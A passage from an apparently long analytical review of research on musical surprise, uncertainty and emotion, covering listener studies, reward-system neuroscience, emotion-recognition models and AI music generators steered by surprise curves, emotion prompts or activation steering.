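Everything is in standard deviations from the average, so an average chord scores zero. The last term is the interaction. Take a chord with surprise one standard deviation above average (+1), at a point where uncertainty is one standard deviation below average (−1). Its predicted pleasantness is −0.314 + 0.137 + 0.104, or −0.07. The four combinations come out as follows:

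| | Unsurprising chord (−1) | Surprising chord (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty (−1) | +0.35 | −0.07 |
| High uncertainty (+1) | +0.28 | −0.56 |

A surprising chord scores much higher when the listener was fairly sure what would come next than when they weren't. Even then, it scores slightly below average and lower than an unsurprising chord in either situation. The diverted cadence, with its unexpected A minor chord, belongs in the top right cell of the table.

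Popular accounts, such as the Max Planck Society's press release *The science of a billboard hit song* (2019), gave a different impression, reporting that people who were sure what was coming and got a surprise "found that pleasant". The release was about an earlier paper from the same group, *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure* (2019), whose abstract reports high pleasure ratings both when chords deviated substantially from a confident expectation and when they fitted an uncertain one.

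The 2024 analysis reused the pleasantness ratings from 2019, so new data can't explain the discrepancy. The most likely explanation is that the earlier description refers only to the interaction, which is the last term of the formula. That term adds 0.10 when surprise and uncertainty are on opposite sides of their averages and subtracts 0.10 when they are on the same side. The 2019 abstract describes exactly the two cases where this term raises the result. But surprise also has its own negative effect, which is three times as large.

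The word "substantially" in the abstract may matter as well. In the formula, each extra standard deviation of surprise changes pleasantness by −0.314 − 0.104 × uncertainty. This change is negative until uncertainty falls to about three standard deviations below average, and few chords are likely to be that low. At that level, a chord three standard deviations more surprising than average scores about +0.4, which is indeed high, but a chord three standard deviations less surprising than average scores about the same. Surprise therefore no longer lowers pleasantness there, but it doesn't raise it either.

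*Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal* describes the 2019 result as a saddle-shaped surface, with pleasure highest when either surprise or uncertainty is high and the other is low. Along a path from both low to both high, pleasure follows an inverted U. With the 2024 coefficients, this curve peaks where surprise and uncertainty are both about 2.2 standard deviations below average, so most chords are on the downward side and the curve supports Berlyne less than it seems to. Gold and colleagues describe the pattern backwards in their introduction but correctly in their discussion.

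A company that took the popular account literally might program a generator to put unlikely chords into predictable passages. By these figures, listeners would usually find those chords less pleasant than the ones they replaced. The passage as a whole might still benefit if a startling chord makes the next one more enjoyable, as Huron's contrastive valence might lead us to expect. The analysis can't show this effect because it relates each chord's rating only to that chord's own surprise.

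The direction of the effect also depends on the kind of surprise. In Cheung and colleagues' analysis, surprise scored by the periodicity pitch model, which works from the sound of the chords, had a positive effect of 0.19 on pleasantness. People tended to prefer chords that contrasted with what they had just heard, as long as the chords weren't improbable for pop music. A single surprise score computed from a recording could therefore mix a kind of surprise that people like with a kind that they don't.

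### Two seconds of music and 784 listeners

Most of these experiments used a few dozen young adults. *Lifetime changes in body maps investigated with music* (Tanaka and Daikoku, 2026) tested 784 Japanese people aged 10 to 88 online. Each person heard eight two-second sequences of four chords, played with an electric piano sound. The study used IDyOM to choose predictable or unpredictable three-chord openings, each followed by a final chord with high or low surprise and high or low uncertainty. People clicked on a body outline to show where they felt something, then rated valence and arousal from 1 to 9.

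After a predictable opening, a final chord with low surprise and low uncertainty had an average valence of 5.92 on a nine-point scale. If the final chord was surprising instead, the average was 5.82, and the margins of error overlap. The lowest average, 5.30, went to sequences whose last chord was unsurprising but came at a moment of high uncertainty. In the 2019 abstract, this combination was one of the two that gave high pleasure. The musical materials differ a good deal, and an uncertain point may be an unsatisfying place for a two-second sequence to stop, but the 2019 finding doesn't look like a general rule.

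The arousal results fit the theory just as poorly. Tanaka and Daikoku write that unexpected endings produced higher arousal, but in both of their examples, which averaged 4.91 and 5.19, the final chord was unsurprising and came at a point of high uncertainty. When a predictable opening led to a final chord that was both surprising and uncertain, average arousal was 4.55, the same as for the fully predictable sequence. Uncertainty may have affected arousal, but surprise had no consistent effect.

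The type of sequence accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in valence and 2 per cent in arousal. With several thousand ratings, the researchers could be confident that these effects were not due to chance, but they may be too small to be much use for steering anyone's feelings. People also clicked relatively more on the chest after surprising chords and on the head after uncertain ones. These clicks are self-reports of sensations, so people's ideas about hearts and emotions could have influenced them.

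In the results, the correlation between age and arousal is 0.24 overall, and 0.29 and 0.32 for two of the more predictable kinds of sequence, although the abstract describes a "strong correlation" between arousal and predictable music across the lifespan. Even these figures may overstate the effect. The reported p-value of 0.04 for the overall correlation is what about 75 data points would give, so the calculation probably used averages for each year of age instead of 784 individuals. In the analysis of individual ratings, age accounted for about 0.6 per cent of the variation in arousal. A further test gave strong evidence against the idea that the effect of age depends on the type of sequence. A service would therefore gain little by using more predictable chords to excite older customers.

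### Surprising chords in the charts

The experiment behind the Max Planck Society's account of "a billboard hit song" didn't test what makes a hit, because all the chord progressions came from songs that had reached the charts. Vincent Cheung, who led the research, nevertheless suggested that the results might help computers write music and predict how well a song would do.

*A Statistical Analysis of the Relationship between Harmonic Surprise and Preference in Popular Music* (2017), by Scott Miles and colleagues, measured how surprising the chords were in the same collection of American chart songs. The quarter of songs that climbed highest had more surprising chords on average than the quarter that climbed least. Surprise also varied more from section to section in the top songs, which is consistent with a surprising verse setting up a reassuring chorus. In 2021 the group reported that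 harmonic surprise in popular songs had risen over the decades, and proposed that musicians need bigger surprises as listeners get used to the old ones.

Surprising chords did worse in the pleasantness ratings, however. Both findings could be true if surprising chords are slightly unpleasant in themselves but make a song more interesting or memorable. The chart comparison can't establish that, because songs also sell because of their singers, lyrics and promotion, and a successful artist may have more freedom to use unusual chords. The studies show that hits and surprising harmony have gone together, but they don't show that a songwriter could get a hit by adding surprise.

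### What the reward system responds to

Much of the interest in musical surprise comes from brain research. The ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that contains the nucleus accumbens, responds to rewards such as food and money. Gold and colleagues cite an analysis of 38 imaging studies in which liking for music was more closely linked to activity there than in any other region. *Neural Mechanism of Musical Pleasure Induced by Prediction Errors* summarises scans in which the striatum released dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, both while people anticipated a musical peak and when the peak gave them chills. According to *Atonal Music*, a review of whether uncertainty can be pleasurable, the anticipation involved the caudate nucleus, in the upper part of the striatum, and the peak involved the nucleus accumbens. The timing fits a theory based on expectation, but those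 scans did not test computed surprise.

Hansen, Dietz and Vuust (2017), in *Predictions and the brain*, distinguish wrongly predicting the next chord from wrongly predicting how much one will like it. A listener may guess the chord wrongly and still get exactly as much pleasure as expected. A reward prediction error is a mistake about liking, the kind of error neuroscientists associate most closely with the nucleus accumbens. IDyOM's surprise score measures only errors in predicting the chord.

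Gold's group used a learning task to show that music can cause reward prediction errors. During a piece of music, participants chose between arbitrary options, such as blue and yellow, which gave different chances of a pleasant or an unpleasant ending. They learned the odds only from experience. Activity in the nucleus accumbens followed the reward prediction error, which is the difference between how rewarding the ending was and how rewarding they expected it to be. De Fleurian, Harrison and colleagues (2019) criticised the experiment in a reply, *Reward prediction tells us less than expected about musical pleasure*. Gold and colleagues later conceded that the task was better suited to studying how people choose actions than how they enjoy music.

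Brain scans of people who were only listening to music have given conflicting results. In *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure*, activity in the amygdala, hippocampus and auditory cortex reflected the interaction between surprise and uncertainty, but activity in the nucleus accumbens reflected only uncertainty. Stefan Koelsch, the senior author, concluded that the nucleus accumbens might not drive musical pleasure as such. In 2023, Gold and colleagues reported that activity in the ventral striatum did reflect an interaction between surprise and liking, in the pattern a reward prediction error would produce. Activity was higher for surprising music that people liked and lower for surprising music they disliked, while liking made little difference when the music was unsurprising.

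The 2023 result is less secure than it sounds. Before the analysis, the researchers chose three brain regions based on earlier studies, which guards against finding patterns by chance. In the chosen region of the ventral striatum, surprise and liking did not interact significantly (p = 0.41). The interaction appeared in an overlapping cluster, which they found by searching with a looser threshold and without correcting for the number of places searched. Plotting an interaction in a cluster that was picked for showing it is likely to make the interaction look stronger than it is. The auditory region on the right side of the brain did pass the stricter test, but its activity fell with surprise whether or not people liked the music. Surprise and uncertainty together did not significantly affect any of the three chosen regions, and their pattern in the striatum cluster didn't resemble the pattern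 of people's liking.

In a third imaging study, Shany and colleagues asked expert musicians to mark the surprising moments instead of computing them. As Gold and colleagues describe it, the ventral striatum responded strongly to surprises in music that listeners liked a lot, and there was no sign of a drop for surprises in music they disliked. Together, these findings make it plausible that the reward system responds to surprise to some extent during listening, but they don't justify treating a surprise score as a measure of reward.

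Experiments that alter the reward system can show whether its activity causes pleasure, which scans can't. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), Ferreri and colleagues gave 27 people three treatments in separate sessions: levodopa, which increases dopamine; risperidone, which blocks some of dopamine's effects; and a placebo. People enjoyed music more, and were willing to spend more money on it, with levodopa than with risperidone. In *Modulating musical reward sensitivity up and down with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2018), Mas-Herrero, Dagher and Zatorre applied magnetic pulses to the left prefrontal cortex, which connects to the striatum. Pulses that excite these pathways increased people's enjoyment, bodily arousal and spending on music, and pulses that inhibit them had the opposite effect.

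These two experiments are the best evidence that dopamine pathways contribute to musical pleasure, but neither tested surprise. A drug can make people enjoy music more without changing the notes, so the results are just as compatible with pleasure from a singer's voice or a good memory.

### Surprise and curiosity

Surprise might also keep people's attention without giving them more pleasure. Gold and colleagues point to experiments in which people and animals gave up money or food for information they couldn't use, such as the answers to trivia questions. Receiving such information activates the ventral striatum. People listening to music constantly make small guesses and then find out whether they were right, so music may appeal to the same desire for information.

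For *Curiosity and Mind Wandering During Music Listening Are Negatively Correlated*, researchers wrote three melodies of 320 equal notes that followed the rules of Western harmony, then shuffled the notes of each melody to make a second set. A computer model confirmed that the shuffled set was less predictable. More curiosity went with less mind wandering. Curiosity may keep the mind on the music, or people may have to pay attention before they can become curious.

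If curiosity does hold attention, that effect could matter more to a streaming service than pleasure does, but this is speculative. Cheung and colleagues consider it plausible that listeners enjoy music as a chance to improve their predictions, but say that evidence for this is still missing. Laboratory volunteers who have agreed to hear every melody also have little reason to behave like streaming customers, who can skip songs.

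### From average ratings to one person's mood

A system that tried to influence a listener would need to predict that listener's response, but these studies mostly predict average responses. Cheung and colleagues decided against analysing individual ratings in their surprise experiment, partly because their statistical model fitted those ratings badly. Gold and colleagues did analyse individuals, and found that how much surprise reduced liking varied considerably from person to person. In Sauvé and colleagues' experiment, individual differences mattered more to the emotion ratings than musical training did, so knowing whether a listener is a musician wouldn't be enough to predict their response.

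Few of the studies have tested their predictions on new data. Cheung and colleagues checked how well their formula predicted the ratings of chords left out of the calculation, and it did better when it included both kinds of surprise. But they left out one chord at a time and kept the rest of the song in, and the ratings for the missing chord were averages over the same 39 people. A commercial system would have to work for songs and listeners it had no data on, which is a much harder test.

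The studies also used unusually bare music. Sauvé and colleagues kept the loudness and instrument constant, Gold and colleagues used a single synthetic flute, and Cheung and colleagues removed the words and tunes from pop songs. These controls are needed to isolate surprise, but they can make it look more important than it is in a full recording, where the voice and beat also affect listeners. They could equally make surprise look less important. Gold and colleagues worry that their flute melodies were too dull to arouse much feeling, so the scans may have missed responses that a favourite song would produce.

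The choice of music affects the results too. Gold and colleagues calculated that even their least uncertain melody had a higher average uncertainty (3.97) than the most uncertain pop progression in Cheung's experiment (3.86). Scores for notes and for chords aren't strictly comparable, but the gap may help explain why the most surprising melodies did badly even when they were relatively predictable. *Context changes judgments of liking and predictability for melodies* reports that people's ratings of a melody shift with what else they hear, so a surprise that works on one playlist might not work on another.

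It is also unclear how repeated listening changes the effect of surprise. Cheung and colleagues cite some studies in which hearing the same music again increased liking and others in which it reduced liking. They also cite evidence that the brain responds less to a surprising chord when the chord sequence is repeated. They suggest that surprise based on the sound itself might recover after a week's gap but not after an immediate repeat, though nobody has yet tested this with their models.

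All these ratings also describe brief reactions to a chord or a short melody, not mood. To find out whether surprise changes mood, researchers would have to measure mood before and after longer listening sessions, and compare music that differs in surprise but is otherwise as similar as possible.

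## What else makes music moving besides surprise?

Computed surprise predicts only a small part of how people respond to music. The most detailed list of other possible causes comes from Patrik Juslin, a psychologist at Uppsala University in Sweden, and colleagues. They call it BRECVEMA, after the initials of eight mechanisms. The examples below follow those in Juslin, Sakka and colleagues' *Emotions, Mechanisms, and Individual Differences in Music Listening* (2022).

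| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Brain stem reflex | A sudden loud chord startles the listener. |
| Rhythmic entrainment | A clubber's heart rate drifts towards a fast techno beat, which feels exciting. |
| Evaluative conditioning | A song that often plays at parties makes someone happy, even if no particular party comes to mind. |
| Contagion | A slow, quiet cello resembles a sad voice, and the listener becomes sad too. |
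| Visual imagery | New-age music makes someone picture a landscape and relax. |
| Episodic memory | A song brings back the day a listener met their partner. |
| Musical expectation | Phrases with no clear key leave the listener uncertain and uneasy. |
| Aesthetic judgment | A concertgoer admires the performer's skill. |

Juslin classes the response to a sudden loud sound as a brain stem reflex and uses "musical expectation" only for responses to the music's structure, such as its melody and harmony. The loud chord in Haydn's "Surprise" Symphony and a diverted cadence can both surprise a listener, but on this account the chord works by reflex and the cadence through expectation.

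### Triggering the mechanisms separately

Juslin, Harmat and Eerola (2013), in *What Makes Music Emotionally Significant?*, tried to trigger four of these mechanisms separately. They edited a computer performance of one piece, adding or removing the features meant to trigger each mechanism, and played the versions to 20 people. The listeners' emotions matched the predictions, but a single synthesised piece is limited evidence for a general theory.

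Juslin, Barradas and Eerola used existing music in a follow-up, *From Sound to Significance*. Sixty people took part in four experiments, 15 in each. Everyone heard one excerpt for each of the four mechanisms, plus a neutral piece that lacked the triggers. One group heard the loud stroke from Haydn's symphony, which the researchers predicted would cause surprise; a slow violin piece by Frank Bridge, for sadness; a Swedish graduation song, for nostalgia and happiness; and the pounding, irregular chords of Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring*, for anxiety.

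They compared the strength of each emotion in the excerpt predicted to produce it with its strength in each of the other four excerpts. The emotion was significantly stronger in the predicted excerpt in 67 of the 80 comparisons across the experiments. The bodily measurements were less convincing. Activity in the muscles for smiling and frowning fitted six of eight predictions, but skin conductance fitted only one of four. On the whole, the results support the idea that music can produce different emotions by different routes, although the excerpts also differed in tempo, instruments and much else.

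People liked the sad violin and cello pieces best, and liked the excerpts that defied their expectations less than any others except the neutral piece. They had chills in 10 per cent of cases with the excerpts that defied expectations and 27 per cent with the loud shocks, though chance could explain that difference. These results don't refute Huron, because the excerpts by Berg and Stravinsky kept listeners uncertain, without the quick relief that Huron thinks makes a diverted cadence enjoyable.

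*The CODA Model*, a review of theories of musical emotion, reports objections that the framework mixes everyday emotions with aesthetic ones and that its account of contagion is too vague.

### Which mechanisms does ordinary music set off?

For the 2022 study, Juslin and colleagues used a wider range of music, drawing 72 pieces at random from 12 genres on Spotify. Each of the 44 listeners heard 40 one-minute excerpts, and after every excerpt they rated 12 emotions and answered a question about each mechanism. Of the mechanisms, captivating rhythm got the highest ratings, while startling events and unpredictability got the lowest.

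This ranking probably understates the role of expectation. The question was whether it was difficult to guess how the music would develop, so a cadence that resolved exactly as expected would not count. People also can't easily report predictions they make unconsciously.

Together, ratings of the eight mechanisms explained an average of 72 per cent of the variation between pieces in each of nine felt emotions. Fourteen acoustic features, such as tempo and timbre, explained 39 per cent. Both figures are inflated because the researchers fitted and tested the models on the same 72 pieces. With so few pieces, 14 sets of random numbers would explain about 20 per cent on average, and eight sets about 11 per cent. The mechanism ratings had a further advantage because the same people rated their feelings and the possible causes one after the other, and someone who has just reported nostalgia is likely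 to report a memory as well.

### Why a song known by heart can still move people

People keep returning to their favourite songs even when they know every note and should have nothing left to predict. Huron attributes this to expectations based on the style, which continue to operate even when the listener remembers the piece.

The evidence for this is mixed. Listeners in Gold's 2019 experiment still preferred medium surprise after repeated hearings, but the brain's response to a surprising chord seems to weaken when the sequence repeats. Neither finding comes from songs people had known for years.

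Music may also move people by bringing back memories. To evoke episodic memories in the four experiments, Juslin and colleagues chose music that Swedes hear on happy occasions, including Mendelssohn's wedding march, a graduation hymn and the theme of a popular summer radio programme. These pieces produced nostalgia and happiness. Of the reported memories, 76 per cent were positive, 24 per cent were mixed and none were purely negative. The familiar pieces also got higher ratings for rhythm, associations and imagery, which suggests that familiarity may activate several mechanisms at once. But the researchers had picked music with happy associations, so the experiments can't show how often a familiar song has this effect.

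People might also enjoy a song more after hearing it repeatedly, even if it doesn't remind them of any particular event, an effect called mere exposure. People tend to prefer familiar music, according to research cited in *Cultural invariance in music-evoked emotions* (Yurdum, Simson and colleagues, 2026). But familiarity doesn't outweigh everything else, since the best-liked excerpts in the four experiments were the violin and cello pieces, which few of the listeners knew.

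These explanations could all be true, but they differ in how well a machine could predict the pleasure from the notes. If the pleasure comes mainly from style-based expectations, it should come at the same unusual chords on every hearing, and a general model of the style could locate them. If it comes mainly from memory, two people who know a song equally well could respond quite differently, and no analysis of the notes would explain why. A good test would track people's feelings from moment to moment as they listened to songs they had known for years.

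### What the performer adds

A measure of surprise based on the score also misses what the performer does. In *Linking melodic expectation to expressive performance timing and perceived musical tension*, Gingras, Pearce and colleagues (2015) had 12 professional harpsichordists record the same unmeasured prelude, a type of French Baroque piece whose notation leaves many note lengths to the player. A harpsichord can't vary its loudness much, so timing was the players' main means of expression. Ten other harpsichordists, 20 other musicians and 20 non-musicians then moved a slider to show how much tension they perceived in the music, which need not match how tense they felt.

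IDyOM's surprise and uncertainty scores modestly predicted the tension ratings, but they added nothing once the analysis included the time between notes. The researchers also used a Granger causality test, which checks whether earlier values of one measurement help predict later values of another, beyond what the second measurement's own past predicts. Timing passed this test for all three groups of listeners, while surprise and uncertainty did not.

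Surprise might still have an indirect effect. The players tended to slow down just before improbable notes, so Gingras and colleagues propose that surprising notes influence the performer's timing, which influences the listener's sense of tension. A Granger causality test can't prove this, because timing and tension might both depend on something else, such as the ends of phrases, where performers usually slow down. An experiment that changed only the timing, in more than one piece, would be more convincing. But the study suggests that a program that chose its notes well could still lose much of their effect by playing them mechanically.

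### Differences between countries and between listeners

If people in different countries felt very different emotions in response to the same song, a global service would need a separate model for each market. Yurdum and colleagues found little sign of this. They asked 124,394 people in 189 countries how short excerpts made them feel, using American chart hits and traditional songs from mostly small societies. For the chart hits, they compared how much of the variation in people's ratings came from the country, the song and the individual. With the variation due to country set at 1, the results were:

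| Source of variation | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 1 | 1 |
| Song | 4 | 77 |
| Individual listener | 12 | 10 |

Arousal depended nearly eight times as much on the song as on the listener, whereas valence depended three times as much on the listener as on the song. A service could therefore reasonably guess how exciting a song would be without knowing who was listening, but would have more trouble guessing how good it would make that person feel. The listener figure reflects how someone rates songs in general, including any habit of giving high ratings. It doesn't measure how much people differ over which songs make them feel good, which is the information needed to personalise a playlist.

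The agreement between countries may also be weaker than it looks. Each person rated only three of 25 emotion words per excerpt, and the researchers filled in the missing ratings statistically. With the filled-in ratings, countries' average ratings of the chart hits typically correlated at 0.70 for valence and 0.93 for arousal. Without them, the median correlation across nine groups of emotions was 0.39, partly because those averages were noisier. Everyone took the test in English, which may have hidden some cultural differences.

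Culture may matter more for the emotions people perceive. Li, Olsen and Thompson (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Biases of Emotion Perception in Music*, played Western violin music and Chinese music for the erhu, a bowed instrument, to 100 Western listeners. The listeners recognised happiness better in the Western music and agitation better in the Chinese music. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar music seems more agitated because it keeps defying listeners' expectations, but they did not measure expectation.

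Musical experience can change what people listen for. In the prelude study, the harpsichordists' tension ratings were most closely related to the timing of upcoming notes, while other listeners' ratings were most closely related to the timing of notes they had just heard. This may be because the harpsichordists knew the style.

The reasons for a feeling also differ between people. When Juslin and colleagues analysed ten listeners separately, happiness was linked to captivating rhythm for nine of them, but for four it was also linked to personal memories. Unpredictable music was clearly linked to greater interest in only four of the ten. Each listener's pattern is tentative because it is based on a small sample of that person's ratings.

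People also enjoy music for different reasons. Tang (2026), in *I feel good… I knew that I would…*, asked 435 people about their favourite piece, using a questionnaire that separates five sources of pleasure: seeking out music, feeling emotions, regulating mood, moving to music and bonding with others. People who saw themselves as more independent reported more pleasure from all five, while those who defined themselves more through their relationships reported more from emotions and bonding. These links appeared between individuals within a region, not between regions. Some people have musical anhedonia, which means they get little pleasure from any music even though they enjoy other things, so a system based on the average response would predict their responses poorly.

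People can dislike music for reasons that have little to do with the notes. Merrill, Frieler and Krause (2026), in *Structure of Musical Dislikes*, surveyed 1,078 people, mostly in the United States, Australia and Singapore, about genres they disliked. Personality and ways of engaging with music explained more of the variation in people's reasons than country did. Stronger dislike went with unpleasant feelings and with a sense that the music belonged to a social world that wasn't theirs. Complexity, the reason closest to surprise, did not predict how strong the dislike was. A surprise score doesn't measure whether someone avoids a song because of who else listens to it.

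### Predicting emotion from sound, words and listening history

Researchers in music emotion recognition train software to predict the emotion in a piece, usually from a recording. They mostly study perceived emotion, which is easier to predict than felt emotion. *A Meta-Analysis of Music Emotion Recognition Studies* (Eerola and Anderson, 2026) combined results published between 2014 and 2024. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings of valence and 0.81 with their ratings of arousal, so they explained about 45 and 66 per cent of the variation. These averages use only the best model from each study, so a typical model would do worse.

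More recent work finds the same difficulty with valence. *Predicting Music Valence and Arousal via Textual and Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model that is no longer among the strongest. Its arousal predictions explained about 70 per cent of the variation, but its valence predictions were worse than giving every song the average rating. The specialised system in *Memo2496* (2025) also made more mistakes about valence than about arousal. Its error rate was highest, at 40 per cent, for unpleasant, high-arousal music, which would include angry or frightening pieces. Classifiers that combine sound with lyrics can do better than those that use only one, since a cheerful tune may have bleak words.

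Felt emotion is harder to predict from sound. Juslin and colleagues cite an attempt by Daly and others that explained less than 5 per cent of the variation, even with brain recordings. Juslin's team explained 39 per cent, but they used ratings averaged over many listeners.

In Gold's brain-scanning experiment, surprise explained about a tenth of the variation in liking. Comparing that with these figures can't show which kind of information is best, because the studies used different music and predicted different things. Sound and surprise also overlap. The audio-based surprise scores that Bjare and colleagues computed rose with loudness and changes in timbre, so a system that already used those features might gain little by adding surprise.

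A company that wanted to move its listeners would probably rely mainly on the sound of its recordings and what it knew about each person, and less on surprise. There is fairly good evidence for using sound to raise or lower arousal, but much weaker evidence for using it to change valence. Personal history could plausibly help, since memories and associations clearly affect what people feel, but none of these studies tested whether a person's listening history improves predictions of their emotions. A streaming log might show that someone played a song every day one summer without showing whether they were happy at the time.

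## Can AI compose music to a chosen level of surprise or emotion?

Researchers have tried telling music generators how surprising the music should be over time, asking them for a particular emotion, and adjusting them in response to people's reactions. Each approach works to some degree, but the evidence that the music has the requested features is much stronger than the evidence that listeners feel the intended emotion.

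### Composing to a surprise curve

*SurpriseNet*, by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2021), is a program that adds chords to a melody. The user draws a line to show where the harmony should be more or less surprising. The program calculates each chord's surprise from the previous chord alone, so an A minor chord after a G major chord gets the same score anywhere in a song.

SurpriseNet is a variational autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. During training, one half compresses a chord sequence into a short code, and the other rebuilds the sequence from that code. Both halves also receive the melody and the sequence's surprise values. To harmonise a new melody, the program combines the melody and the surprise values from the user's line with a random code, so the same request can produce different chords each time.

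In the published examples, a flat line at zero gave a single repeated chord, and a line at the maximum gave a new chord almost every two beats, the shortest interval the program allows. A line that rose halfway through gave two bars of C major and then more varied chords. But when the line dipped in the middle, the chords didn't follow it. The rank correlation between requested and actual surprise was 0.52, so the program followed the line only loosely. Chen and colleagues did not want a perfect match, because the program would then have to ignore the melody. They did not test the chords on listeners.

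Bjare, Lattner and Widmer (2024), in *Controlling Surprisal in Music Generation via Information Content Curve Matching*, found a way to control surprise without training a new generator. Their method works with any generator that builds a piece step by step. They used one that had learned from recordings of piano performances. The method has five steps:

1. The user sets a target curve for how surprising the music should be at each moment.
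2. The generator proposes several continuations of the music so far, each about 0.3 seconds long.
3. The program calculates the surprise of each note's pitch and timing, and combines these values into a smooth curve. A note counts fully when it has just sounded, half as much a second later, and not at all after two seconds.
4. The program measures the area between each continuation's curve and the target curve.
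5. It keeps the continuation with the smallest area and returns to step 2, until the piece is long enough.

Suppose the target rises from 2.0 to 3.0 over the next 0.3 seconds, and the generator proposes three continuations:

| | After 0.1 s | After 0.2 s | After 0.3 s | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | |
| Continuation A | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| Continuation B | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.04 |
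| Continuation C | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.42 |

To get the area for A, the program adds the three gaps (0.2, 0.6 and 1.0) and multiplies the total by 0.1 seconds. It keeps B, which is closest to the target.

High targets are harder to meet because the generator rarely proposes low-probability notes. When the target is high, the program therefore makes the generator's probabilities more even, so that unusual notes come up more often. It still calculates surprise from the original probabilities.

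The researchers tested how well the method could follow curves taken from ten-second excerpts of real music. With only one continuation at each step, and therefore no choice, the average area between the curves was 8.41. With 16 continuations of 0.2 seconds each, it was 2.71.

They also tested whether people could hear the difference. Twenty-nine people, most with more than five years of musical training, heard the program continue the openings of Mozart sonata movements and picked which of five simple curves each continuation followed. They scored 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.2. They were best at recognising a sudden rise in surprise and worst at recognising a gradual fall. The test favoured the program, because the researchers had generated 200 continuations for each curve and opening and used only the 25 that fitted best.

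Listeners may also have recognised a rising curve partly because the music got busier. The method adds up surprise over recent notes, so two notes with a surprise of 2 count as much as one note with a surprise of 4, and a fast run of ordinary notes can meet a high target. Of the musical features the researchers examined, the number of notes per second had the highest correlation with their measure. The researchers didn't ask listeners how the music made them feel.

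One of the three researchers worked at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris. The group suggests that a future version could calculate surprise with a model trained on music the user already knows, so the curve would be based on that person's expectations. In principle, the method could also work on finished audio, using the model that Bjare and colleagues later built to estimate surprise from recordings.

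### Asking for an emotion

The simplest way to ask a music generator for an emotion is to type its name. Go, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Almoclips*, did this with 12 words, including "happy", "angry", "gloomy" and "calm". They made 991 ten-second instrumental clips with four open-source generators and two commercial ones, Suno and Udio. To test perceived emotion, they had 111 Korean speakers rate how pleasant and how arousing the emotion conveyed by each clip was. The targets were published ratings of the words' own valence (pleasantness) and arousal.

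All six systems made music that sounded more neutral than the emotion words in their prompts. Music from Suno and Udio also tended to sound more pleasant than intended, and music from the open-source systems less pleasant. The systems conveyed arousal better than valence. Ratings for high-arousal and low-arousal requests were well separated, but ratings for pleasant and unpleasant requests overlapped a lot. For Suno and Udio, ratings for words such as "angry" or "scared" covered much the same range as those for "happy" or "excited". Software that recognises emotion in existing music is also worse at valence than arousal.

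The bias towards neutral is hard to interpret because the study had no human-composed music for comparison. Ten seconds of music by a person might also seem less angry than the word "angry". The study also used only one-word prompts, and a detailed description of the tempo, instruments and mood might work better.

*How Well Do Generative Music Models Follow Emotion Conditioning?* (2026) compared the emotion of source tracks with that of music generated from text or audio prompts. For MusicGen with text prompts, one of the two best systems, the correlation with the source was 0.52 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. The paper still concludes that generators preserve valence more reliably than arousal, because their errors on valence were smaller. This seems to contradict the finding above about valence, but the errors could be smaller simply because the tracks differed less in valence. Text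 prompts worked better than audio prompts, and one generator's output had almost no correlation with the emotion of its audio prompts.

Other generators take the target as numbers. *AffectMachine-Pop* (2025) describes a system that composes pop music in real time for any chosen combination of valence and arousal. Its 24-person listening study also measured perceived emotion. *Story2MIDI* (2025) generates music to match the emotion of a written text, and reports that average note length differed between high-arousal and low-arousal pieces. That difference is evidence that the system has learned a musical convention, but not that its music affects listeners.

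Tests of felt emotion are less common. In *Wearable Music2Emotion* (2025), people rated their own valence and arousal after listening to generated music, and their ratings mostly matched the intended emotion. Pleasant, calm feelings were the hardest to produce. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) describes a similar study by Gao and colleagues, in which 22 people heard 75 clips from three generators. Listeners recognised "energetic" more accurately than calmer categories such as "peaceful", and the emotions they recognised were associated with those they felt. That association could be partly due to asking the same people both questions.

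### Changing the generator from inside

A prompt can only have the effect that the generator has learned to associate with its words. Activation steering works on the network itself. As a generator produces music, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, for example by comparing the activations for opposite prompts. They can then add this pattern during generation, without retraining the network. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) gives the following formula:

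new activations = original activations + α × β × pattern

Here β is the pattern's greatest strength in a set of examples, and the user sets α anywhere from 0 to 1. If β is 8 and α is 0.5, the program adds the pattern multiplied by 4.

*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) controls mood and other concepts in three audio generators by changing their internal activations. The best results came from changing only the few layers most closely linked to the concept. Changing every layer except those gave much worse results. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) uses schedules that strengthen or weaken a musical feature as the piece goes on, which might let a user build and release tension.

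A constant push on the generator's activations can be stronger than necessary. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a system that adjusts the push according to how far the activations are from their target. This needed 62 to 67 per cent less intervention than a constant push. The system responds only to the generator's activations, not to listeners' reactions.

These results concern control over the music, and control over people's feelings would need separate tests. The 2025 work on interpretable concepts included human participants, but they judged whether the researchers had labelled the patterns suitably. Steering would matter for covert influence because it leaves the prompt unchanged. A company could steer the music towards excitement, and someone who had typed "simple melody" would have no way of knowing. None of these papers reports a company doing this.

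### Does AI music move people as much as human music?

In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026) compared two Suno tracks, one calm and one upbeat, with a matching pair by a human producer who had received the same instructions. The 152 listeners were in three groups that differed in what they had been told about the tracks' origins. After each track, they completed a checklist of the emotions they felt. The two calm tracks made listeners feel about equally relaxed. The human upbeat track made listeners feel more energetic than the AI one did in two of the three groups.

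Participants also compared the two tracks in each pair. They judged the human track more effective at conveying the intended emotion in 59 per cent of cases and the AI track in 34 per cent. But they preferred the AI track in 51 per cent of cases and the human track in 43 per cent. People can therefore like one track more and still think another conveys the intended emotion better. The study used only one track of each kind, so the results may not apply to other music. One of its two authors also worked for the company that supplied the human tracks.

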